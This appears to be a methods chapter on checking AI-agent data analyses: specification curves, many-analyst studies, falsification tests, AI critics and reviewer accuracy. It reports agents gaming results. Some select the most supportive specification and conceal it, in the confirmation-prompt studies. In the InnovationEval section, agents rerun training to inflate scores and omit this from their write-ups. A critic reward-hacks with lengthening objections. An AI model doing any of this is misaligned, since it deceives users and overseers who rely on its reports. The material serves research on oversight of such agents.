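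If the results differ, somebody has to find out why. A vote among several runs would not have corrected the error about Imperial County if all the runs had relied on the same website.

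## What if several defensible analyses disagree?

Two analysts can start from the same question and data, make no mistakes, and still get different answers, because many choices in a specification have more than one reasonable option. Ten choices with two reasonable options each give 1,024 possible specifications, and the finished report often shows only one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

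In a 2018 study, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

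In a 2022 study, 73 teams answered the same question about immigration and support for social policy that researchers later gave to agents. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers looked for the choices responsible, but the ones they identified explained only 2.6% of the variation.

### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve is a chart of the estimates from many specifications, sorted by size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Suppose the official from the earlier example now has a sound estimand, the effect of automatic registration on turnout among eligible residents, and wants to compare the state with others that kept the old rules. The official must still decide whether to use neighbouring states or all states, and whether to adjust for age and income. The official must also decide whether to include the 2020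 election, because the pandemic led many states to expand postal and early voting that year. These three choices give eight specifications, shown here with invented results in percentage points.

| Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Comparison states | 2020 election | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −2.0 to 1.2 | Neighbours | Out | Yes |
| −0.1 | −1.7 to 1.5 | Neighbours | Out | No |
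| 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 | Neighbours | In | Yes |
| 0.7 | −0.7 to 2.1 | Neighbours | In | No |
| 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 | All | Out | Yes |
| 1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 | All | Out | No |
| 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.2 | All | In | Yes |
| 2.6 | 1.6 to 3.6 | All | In | No |

The left-hand columns show the range of estimates, and in four of the eight specifications the interval excludes zero. The right-hand columns show that the choice of comparison states affects the estimate most. The average is about 0.1 points with neighbouring states and 2.1 with all states, while the other two choices each move it by less than a point. So the official should spend the time working out which states make a fair comparison.

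The median, 1.15, would be a poor summary because it falls in the gap between the two groups. Counting the significant results would be no better, because all eight specifications use largely the same elections and so their results are not independent. Trying four sets of adjustments instead of two for the all-states comparison alone would give eight significant results out of 12 but add almost no new information.

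### Nearly 5,000 AI analysts

Studies with dozens of human teams take months or years to organise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead used AI agents to test three hypotheses, each on its own dataset: that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the estimand for each hypothesis, so that agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things, and left all other choices to the agents.

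They ran four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from the open-weight Qwen family, with five versions of the prompt. A separate copy of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the auditor. It read the full record of each run and rejected runs with faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand.

| Prompt | What the agent learned about the user's wishes | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
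| Neutral | The analysis should be rigorous and transparent | 23% |
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on the result | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | The agent should search widely and present the most supportive defensible specification | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but the report should not mention it, and the user doesn't care how the agent does it | 57% |

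Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed, but the approved runs still disagreed with each other. On television news, some found a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as the number of control variables, the type of regression and how the agent combined survey years.

The prompt also changed the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The auditor removed many of the most aggressive searches, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

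The milder prompts are more relevant to most users, who would never write a prompt like the last one. Changing the prompt from sceptical to enthusiastic shifted the results only modestly. So a user who mentions expecting an effect probably does little harm, but one who keeps asking the agent to find support for it may well get it.

The 67% depends on the auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected 18% of that model's runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, but the auditor may also have been more likely to accept analyses done the way its own model does them.

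### Choices that nobody listed

A specification curve requires a list of analytic choices, and any list drawn up in advance will miss some. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from the agents' analyses in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* did not fit the list used to classify them. If an unlisted choice largely determines the result, the chart will show a spread that none of the listed choices explains.

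Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to work from the code instead. A language model extracts each concrete choice from each analysis and links it to the lines of code and text it came from. It then merges descriptions of the same action and groups alternative options for the same decision, such as different ways to treat missing values. When it can't determine whether two options are the same, it prompts a person to decide. ForkSCOPE also marks "silent decisions", which are in the code but not in the report.

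Many of those choices concern data preparation, which reports often describe in a sentence or two. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task a junior analyst might get. The models had to combine 12 years of records on public appointments in New Brunswick, calculate how often departments reappointed people, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran every combination of model, prompting method and temperature setting (which controls how random a model's output is) ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

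Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, even at temperature zero. The slopes varied in size and sign, although the relationship was not significant in most runs. The files almost always had the right columns and plausible values. The differences arose earlier, when the code sorted the records, handled missing department names or determined which appointment counted as a person's first.

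The models wrote their code in one go, without seeing the results, so agents that inspect their data may do better. Some of the spread came from errors, such as leaving out one of the 12 files, rather than from defensible choices. A reviewer should fix such errors before treating the remaining spread as genuine disagreement.

### Same estimates, different verdict

The conclusion of an analysis can also change while its numbers stay almost the same. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* separates the design layer, which contains the choices that produce the estimates, from the verdict layer, which is the step from those estimates to a statement such as "the hypothesis is supported".

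The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They repeated this with a prompt that told the agent it believed the hypothesis, and then with one that told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs declaring support, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
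| Runs declaring support, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Runs declaring support, told to select | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Significantly negative estimates, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Significantly negative estimates, told to select | 26.0% | 24.7% |

Negative estimates favour the hypothesis. Claude Code's share of negative estimates rose by about seven percentage points, which could be chance with 20 runs, but its verdicts went from mostly no to almost always yes. Anyone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had little effect.

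The researchers attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. With the instruction to select, only eight did, and Claude Code declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule.

That can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs declared support, at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so, whereas none of the 11 with a rule did under the neutral prompt. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Codex wrote no explicit rule in any of its neutral plans and still changed its verdict very little. A written rule may help, but someone other than the agent has to apply it.

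To check the design layer, a reviewer needs to see every estimate the agent produced, not just those in the report, and judge whether the choices behind them are reasonable. Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run with the neutral prompt, so an agent may have many to choose from.

Checking the verdict takes less work. The reviewer applies the decision rule to the table of estimates before reading the agent's conclusion, then compares the two verdicts. In the turnout example, suppose the rule required a significant increase in at least six of the eight specifications. Only four show one, so the analysis does not support the claim. An agent looking for support could point out that six of the eight estimates are positive, even though two of those six are not significant. One Claude Code run similarly declared support because 16 of its 18 main effects were in the predicted direction.

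A program can catch the crudest mismatches between an estimate and the conclusion drawn from it. In fewer than 1% of the runs in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the agent got the direction of support wrong, for instance by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate was in the opposite direction. The AI auditor missed some of these errors, so Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a script that compared the estimate's sign with the predicted sign.

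### The best of many identical runs

Agents can also get a convenient result without changing the method. In InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, two agents each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. The researchers compared the agents' results with the gains from a technique that people had published recently and that the models had not seen.

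Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that two agents, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made little progress and then repeated near-identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. According to the logs, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. After the researchers excluded these gains and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

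Even a little random variation can produce a respectable gain this way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that an agent's benchmark score from a single run per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will average about 2.3 points above the method's true score, and published improvements are often no larger than that.

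A reviewer can deal with this by rerunning the winning version several times with new random seeds and using the average. Testing it on new data is better, because the agent may have fitted its method to quirks of the old data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the gains that agents made by tuning on one year's data shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

### Deciding before seeing the results

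The most direct remedy is to fix the estimand, the main specification and the decision rule before the agent sees any results. Fixing the estimand alone is not enough, since the agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* all had a fixed estimand and still disagreed. A fuller plan can reduce disagreement a lot. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which shows that the documentation left little open, though agents following a poor specification could cluster just as tightly.

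The plan also has to name the main model, whose estimate will be used to answer the question. In the immigration study, Claude Code's neutral plans implied about 20 models each, but every run produced more than its plan called for. Extra models are useful checks on the main one, but if the plan doesn't name a main one, the agent can choose it after running them all.

Physicists go further with blind analysis, in which they develop, test and finalise the whole procedure before looking at the results in the data that will decide the question. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue that agents should work the same way, using only simulated data while they optimise an analysis. This prevents an agent from tuning its method to chance fluctuations in the real data. The final run on real data may also expose bugs that the simulations didn't.

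Most fields lack simulations as good as those in physics. A social scientist could instead shuffle the outcome column, so that turnout figures no longer match their states, and let the agent write and debug its code on that file. But shuffling can hide problems that ought to change the plan, such as a jump in a state's turnout figures when it changes how it counts turnout. Anyone who changes the plan after seeing the real results should say so in the report and give both versions.

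Hiding the data may also fail if the answer was in the model's training data. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. This matters less for a new question, but the real data still have to be stored where the agent can't open them.

### Reporting every run

If the plan was not fixed in advance, readers need to know what else the agent tried. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts along with the code and data. Seeing the prompt would have helped a reader of Claude Code's 18 favourable verdicts, because the agent was doing what the prompt asked. But a user who runs an agent 20 times can delete 19 of the folders, and nothing in the remaining one will show that the others existed. Someone who commissions an analysis can ask for the records kept by the system that launched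 the runs, because those are harder to alter or delete.

Reporting the whole distribution of results makes it harder to select only a preferred one. Cui and Alexander recommend repeating any analysis done by a language model and using models from at least two providers. Even then, the spread of results depends on which analytical choices the models tend to make. In the immigration study, a quarter of the sampled human teams included Eastern European countries in at least one statistical model, but only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the 20 Codex runs did. If including those countries changes the results, the agents' analyses will make the question look more settled than it is.

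A serious objection to reporting a distribution is that it may mix good analyses with bad ones. Balaji and colleagues cite the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, who argue that researchers rarely justify the alternatives they include, and that an uncurated collection can become an analytic "black hole". Adding more bad analyses can pull the average further from the truth or make a clear result look doubtful, because their errors don't cancel out.

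The answer is to remove poor specifications, but choosing which to remove gives the analyst another chance to steer the result. Reviewers should therefore judge each option without knowing which way it moves the estimate, so ForkSCOPE's viewer hides that information. In the turnout example, a reviewer could look only at the elections before the policy. If turnout was already growing more slowly in the full set of states than in the official's state, but at the same rate in the neighbouring states, the all-states comparison would overstate the effect. The reviewer would then drop the four specifications that use it, leaving four with estimates close to zero. If turnout had grown at the same rate in both groups as in the official's state, the earlier elections would give no reason to prefer either comparison, and the official's report should include both answers.

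## How does a reviewer try to prove an analysis wrong?

In the last example, the reviewer tried to refute the analysis by comparing turnout trends before the policy, which must match for the comparison to be fair. A reviewer can do the same with other analyses by writing down the conclusion, listing what else would have to be true if it held, and testing the item most likely to be false.

A reviewer should test something the conclusion depends on. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, requires each proposal to state in advance which result would support it and which would count against it. Without such a statement, a reviewer can easily attack a point that doesn't affect the conclusion. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent miscalculated a study's power (its chance of detecting an effect of a given size). It counted a factor of six twice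 and reported 23%, when the standard method gives about 8–14%. When the agent reviewed its own paper, it called this calculation the strongest contribution and criticised a side interpretation that the paper had already hedged.

### The falsification-first argument

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that refutation should be the main job of agents that analyse data. Tests catch bad software written by an agent, but an agent working on existing data can keep changing the exclusions, variables and models. Each attempt adds another plausible explanation, and someone has to run an experiment to rule any of them out.

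They therefore want readers to treat such results as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and as incomplete until they come with the best attempt to refute them. Researchers often skipped these attempts because they took time. But if an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can try to refute it just as easily.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents find support for a claim. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores, which run from 0 to 27, fell by 0.045 points per extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase in vitamin D, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.060.

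The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the two results are compatible. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small association. It also ignored the survey's sampling design, as instructed, so the two analyses were not equally good.

The second agent looked for a specification in which the effect disappears, as a hostile reviewer might. One usually exists, so finding it proves little. Running many tests can also make a sound analysis look wrong. If a reviewer runs 20 independent tests on a sound analysis, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. The reviewer should choose the tests in advance, report all of them, and prefer tests for which the right answer is known.

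The standard is still useful when nobody can run a new experiment, because many claims have consequences that can be checked against existing data. An official can't rerun an election, but can check whether turnout was already rising. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system in which agents design a series of such tests on existing databases while limiting the overall rate of false positives.

Some rival explanations will survive every test an agent runs. For example, depressed people may have less vitamin D because they go outdoors less. A survey that measured depression and vitamin D at the same time can't distinguish this from an effect of vitamin D on mood, so it supports only the conclusion that the two are associated.

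### Tests with a known answer

| Test | What a sound analysis should give | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcome | No effect, apart from chance | Standard errors that are too small, some kinds of leakage |
| Pretend the policy began earlier | No effect at the false date | Trends that began before the policy |
| Use an outcome the policy can't affect | No effect | Other changes that happened at the same time |
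| Simulate data with a known effect | The same effect, within chance | Wrong signs, wrong formulas, lost data |
| Remove a suspiciously strong predictor | A modest fall in accuracy | A predictor that contains the answer |
| Calculate one row by hand | The same value | Wrong definitions, units or joins |
| Change the input in a way whose effect is known (a metamorphic test) | The expected change in the output | Duplicated rows, results that depend on row order |

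The simulation test would have caught the faulty power calculation. A reviewer could have generated 1,000 datasets containing the assumed effect, run the planned test on each and counted how often it detected the effect. The count would have been around 80 to 140 rather than 230.

Running a test also gives better evidence than asking a model for its opinion. In experiments with small coding models, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that the useful criticism came from executing the code, while having a model judge its own answer produced no clear gain in accuracy.

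### 200 shuffled copies

In the earlier hospital trial of a new discharge routine, the agent's regression wrongly treated 1,000 patients on 20 wards as independent. To test the regression, the reviewer shuffles the outcomes 200 times so that any remaining link with the routine is due to chance, and each time runs the whole pipeline and records the p-value.

If the pipeline is sound, about 10 of the 200 copies (5%) should give a p-value below 0.05, though any number from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. If 60 do, the standard errors are wrong or information is leaking.

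In this trial, the true standard error is 1.86 times the one the regression reports, so an estimate only 1.06 true standard errors from zero looks significant. Estimates land at least that far from zero by chance about 29% of the time, so the reviewer should expect about 58 significant results.

However, the reviewer will see this only if the shuffle matches how the hospital assigned the treatment, which means moving the outcomes of whole wards together. The problem comes from the similarity between patients on the same ward, and shuffling patients individually would break up that similarity. The count would then be close to 10, and the faulty regression would pass.

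To test a predictive model, the reviewer shuffles the training labels and retrains it. Its performance should then fall to chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, gives this as about 0.5 on the common ROC-AUC scale. A much higher score suggests leakage or a mistake in the evaluation.

After each shuffle of the labels, the reviewer has to repeat every step that used them, including the choice of variables. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compared shuffling with and without repeating the selection steps on one dataset. With the steps repeated, the score that chance exceeds one time in 20 rose from 0.676 to 0.715, so a model scoring 0.70 would pass the incomplete test but fail the proper one. Skipping the retraining altogether is worse. *bioLeak* (2026) explains that comparing a model's existing predictions with shuffled labels shows only that the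 predictions are related to the real outcomes, which is true of models with or without leakage.

Shuffling also misses a predictor that contains the answer. Suppose a model predicts readmission from the number of letters sent to a patient, and the hospital sends an extra letter after each readmission. Shuffling the outcome breaks that link, so the score falls to chance and the analysis passes the test. Removing the predictor is a better test. If accuracy drops sharply, the reviewer should find out when the hospital recorded the number of letters. The drop alone doesn't prove leakage, since some legitimate predictors are very strong.

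### False dates and planted controls

The false-date test needs only the data the official already has. The reviewer removes every election held since automatic registration began, moves the policy's start date in the script four years earlier, and runs the script again. The comparison with all states put the policy's effect at about two percentage points. If the false date gives 1.5 points, most of the two-point estimate probably comes from a trend that began before the policy.

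The reviewer could check an outcome that the policy shouldn't affect, such as turnout among people who had registered years before. Automatic registration did little for them, so a two-point rise in their turnout would suggest another cause, such as a closer race. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. It works only if the other suspected cause would also affect these voters.

Researchers also plant negative controls to test how well a system decides which findings to report. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 150 claims about brain scans, each with a deliberate flaw. In 42 of them, the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between patients and healthy people. Four methods of deciding what to report accepted between 79% and 100% of these claims. Two of the methods relied on language models,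 which accepted the claims despite being given figures showing how strongly the site was related to the group.

CONFIRM instead uses a fixed rule that withholds a finding if a recorded site or scanner variable differs between the groups and is missing from the statistical model. This rule rejected all 42. The result is less impressive given that the researchers designed the flaws to break the requirements CONFIRM checks, and that the rule can't detect a difference nobody recorded. The language models' failure is more informative, because they had the relevant evidence and didn't act on it.

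Strict tests also reject true findings. CONFIRM's strictest setting withheld 59% of the claims that the published literature supports. Of those withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in a second dataset, so either the literature is too optimistic or the second dataset was too small to show the effect.

### Changing the input

Metamorphic tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer, because the reviewer only needs to know how the answer should change when the input changes. For example, reordering the rows should leave an estimate unchanged, and swapping the treatment and control labels should reverse its sign.

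This can expose the bad join in the earlier readmission example. The agent's table had 1,100 rows, 170 of them marked as readmitted, for a rate of 15.5%. The reviewer adds one more visit row for each of the 130 readmitted patients. The same 130 patients out of 1,000 were readmitted, so the rate should not change. But the faulty join now returns 300 marked rows out of 1,230, and the rate rises to 24.4%. The reviewer can find the error this way without knowing that the correct rate is 13.0%.

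A reviewer can also vary the request and compare the results. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system that rewords a question about a database and compares the results of the queries a model writes for each version. If the results differ, the model probably misread at least one version. Sometimes, though, the rewording has changed the meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) applied such tests to language models. Of the 937 failed tests that the researchers examined by hand, only about 62% revealed real faults.

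He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, turned the claims in research papers into tests. Their software, ARATEST, can check a claim against the paper's own tables or have an agent rerun the code with new random seeds, reordered rows or data that contain no effect. They could write a faithful test, and had the evidence to run it, for only 54 of 243 claims. Of the 40 tests with a clear result, eight failed. Two failures came from errors in published papers, where the text contradicted the table, and the papers' authors confirmed both. Four came from mistakes in the structured records made from the papers, so a failed test may reflect an error in the reviewer's record of a paper rather than in the paper itself.

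A result can also pass without being tested. He and colleagues warn that this will happen if an agent is supposed to change the random seed but doesn't.

### Setting reviewers against each other

Someone still has to think of the right test, and a second reviewer with a reason to find fault may help. In critique, one model lists the flaws in another's work. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge, human or AI, decides who is right. Both methods rely on the assumption that pointing out a flaw in a false claim is easier than verifying a true one.

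A judge can reject a bad analysis for the wrong reason, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge found the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for testing these two abilities separately. They contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with errors marked or described by experts. A model has to say whether a solution is sound and identify any flaw in it. Some models that were about equally good at judging soundness differed widely in how well they identified the flaws.

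The programming set included faulty explanations of whether a piece of code worked. Human experts identified the fault in about 60% of explanations that reached the wrong verdict, but in only 26% of those that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. The second figure may be low partly because experts disagreed about what counted as the fault. Still, reviewers may be more likely to miss bad reasoning when an analysis's answer looks right.

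Whether a critic helps seems to depend on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critique. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

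Debate may also help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate made no significant difference. Even after reading a debate, people were often wrong, and their accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above guessing.

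Critics can also win unfairly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematics problems. It learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until they limited the length of its objections. Anyone using an AI critic could set a similar limit by asking for one short objection with a test that would settle it.

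None of these debate experiments gave the judge a dataset and an analysis script. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It planted errors in a paper about an agent's work on protein mutations and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the full research record and an AI auditor they could question, and found an average of 3.50. The groups were tiny, though, and access to the record may explain much of the difference. The auditor was an assistant rather than an opponent, although one participant argued with it and got it to withdraw a false alarm.

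A critic may be more useful before the analysis is finished. In every run described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the critic changed how the agent measured or compared things. One agent had planned to calibrate and validate its method against the same map, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the criticism, it switched to farmers' declarations.

### When the reviewer shares the mistake

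A test can rule out only the errors it can detect, and some disagreements don't come from errors. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing views produced 160 analyses of four datasets. An AI review found no major methodological error in 137 of them, and the two sides' pass rates did not differ significantly. A reviewer can't use refutation to choose between two defensible specifications unless one of them makes a prediction that fails.

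Errors are harder to catch when the reviewer has misunderstood the question in the same way as the author. In the original turnout example, the agent divided 630,000 votes by the 900,000 registered voters instead of the 1,000,000 eligible residents. A good metamorphic test would add 100,000 registrations without changing the number of votes or eligible residents. The official's measure stays at 63%, while the agent's falls from 70% to 63%, which reveals the wrong denominator. But a reviewer who also thinks turnout means votes divided by registrations will expect that fall and record a pass.

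Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system for climate analysis, therefore uses two reviewers from different model families, though these can still share a misunderstanding. A better safeguard is for the official, or someone else who knows what the question means, to write down the expected result of each test before the reviewer runs it.

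## How reliable are AI reviewers?

AI reviewers, which are language models used to look for errors in an analysis, have improved very quickly. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues) tested ten models, and the best found about a fifth of the known errors in a set of published papers. By July 2026, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott) reported that one model found 99% of the known errors in a set of policy studies. The two tests used different papers and different kinds of error, so progress explains only part of the difference. Neither figure measures how many of a reviewer's complaints are right.

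### Counting the hits and judging the rest

Suppose a researcher plants one error in each of 20 reports on voter turnout and asks an AI reviewer to list every problem it finds, and the reviewer lists 60.

A listed problem counts as a hit only if it is in the right place and describes the planted error. If the planted error is a wrong denominator in a sentence about turnout, a reviewer that only criticizes the sentence's wording has not found it. If 16 of the 60 listed problems are hits, each on a different one of the 20 planted errors, recall is 80%.

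An expert then has to judge the other 44, which can change the precision a lot. If 14 of the 44 are real errors, precision is 30 out of 60, or 50%, rather than the 27% a researcher would have reported by treating them all as false alarms.

Experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports without assistance and were right only 60.8% of the time. If experts judged an AI reviewer's complaints with the same accuracy, a reviewer that was always right would appear to have a precision of about 61%, and one that was always wrong would appear to have a precision of about 39%. Judging a complaint is probably easier than checking a claim from scratch, because the expert knows where to look. But an expert in a hurry may accept a confident explanation too readily.

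### Errors that the authors admitted

Son and colleagues built their benchmark, SPOT, from real errors, not planted ones, in 83 papers from 2024 or later. They looked for errors on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and in the notes that authors attach to preprints they withdraw. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. That left 91 errors, of which 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

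OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. It found about 19 of the 91 errors and made about 300 other complaints, or between three and four per paper. No other model's recall was above about 10%. Four runs of o3 together found 37.8% of the errors, but the user then has four lists of complaints to read.

These averages hide large differences between types of error. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. SPOT has 37 errors in equations and proofs and 27 duplicated figures, but only six errors that concern statistics or the set-up of an experiment, so o3's overall recall on SPOT is a poor guide to how well it would review a regression.

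The precision figure is also doubtful. Son and colleagues counted every complaint not on their list as a false alarm, because their case studies suggested that the papers were very unlikely to contain further errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) casts doubt on this. It used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or claims that don't match the results. Human experts judged 316 of the checker's findings and confirmed 83.2% of them.

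The gap between o3's 6.1% and the GPT-5 checker's 83.2% is partly due to GPT-5 being a newer model, but probably more to how an error was defined. Finding a slip in a formula counted as a success for the GPT-5 checker even if nothing depended on it, while SPOT contains only errors serious enough for a correction or retraction. Someone deciding whether to act on a report needs the stricter definition.

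### A thousand policy papers that nobody had reviewed

The largest improvement in recall comes from a test built for AI-written research. Between January and April 2026, University of Zurich economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to generate 1,000 empirical papers for Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation). Each paper estimated the effect of a policy such as a tax, subsidy or law. They did not know how good the papers were, because having skilled people review them all would have cost too much. They needed an automated reviewer and a way to check whether its reviews were reliable.

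They began with a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the types of error a policy evaluation can contain. To explain what a reviewer should check, they describe an imaginary paper. Its AI author claims to have downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, run a two-way fixed effects regression (one that allows for lasting differences between places and for changes that affect every place at once), and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each part of that claim is either true or false, and a reliable reviewer should report every false part.

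Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott then measured what share of the errors each of 80 configurations found, where a configuration is a model with its settings and surrounding software. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

Costs fell just as fast. The lowest price for 50% recall dropped about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall dropped more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of mostly open-weight models were especially good value. These prices are for reviewers that miss at least half of the errors, though, and one with 99% recall may cost far more.

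The 99% figure applies to papers with one planted error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, and the two-error test covers only 18 configurations, which do not yet include all the newest models. The drop in recall is a serious limit for reviewing AI-made work. In *Into the Unknown*, six of the nine agents failed about a third or more of their integrity items, so a typical paper from one of them had many faults.

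A moderate fall in recall makes a clean review much less reliable. Suppose half of 1,000 papers contain an error and the reviewer raises no false alarms. At 99% recall, it passes 505 papers, of which five (1%) are wrong. At 80% recall, it passes 600, of which 100 (17%) are wrong. A user can guard against missed errors by fixing those the reviewer finds and running the review again, in case one error caused it to miss another.

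The evidence on precision was weaker than the evidence on recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best recall when they selected it, not on the model that reached 99% recall. A model can raise its recall just by flagging more problems, so the two results don't show that any single reviewer has both high recall and high precision.

They also found that the reviewers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when a paper needs no human review. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 95 of every 100 papers that a reviewer passes with 95% confidence turn out to be sound. An organisation could then send only the doubtful papers to people. Without well-calibrated scores, even papers passed with high confidence need some human checking.

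The codebook also limits the test, because missing an error type that nobody has listed can't lower a reviewer's score. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers everything. They have run their reviewers on all 1,000 papers but were still analysing the results in September.

### Why planted errors may be easier

A planted error often contradicts the rest of the paper. If a researcher changes 63% to 36% in a table but not in the abstract, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two. An agent that misunderstands turnout uses registered voters in its code, table and abstract, and may even defend the choice in the methods section. No two passages disagree, so the reviewer can't find the error without knowing what the official wanted.

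A reviewer may also find planted errors more easily than real ones if it works from the same list of error types as the person who planted them, since real errors can take forms that nobody anticipated.

The errors in SPOT, on the other hand, may be harder to find than those in an ordinary draft, because each one got past the paper's authors, and often past journal referees, before somebody noticed it. An agent's report that no one has read still contains its obvious mistakes, so a reviewer should find a larger share of its errors. SPOT can't contain the hardest errors, though, because nobody has discovered them.

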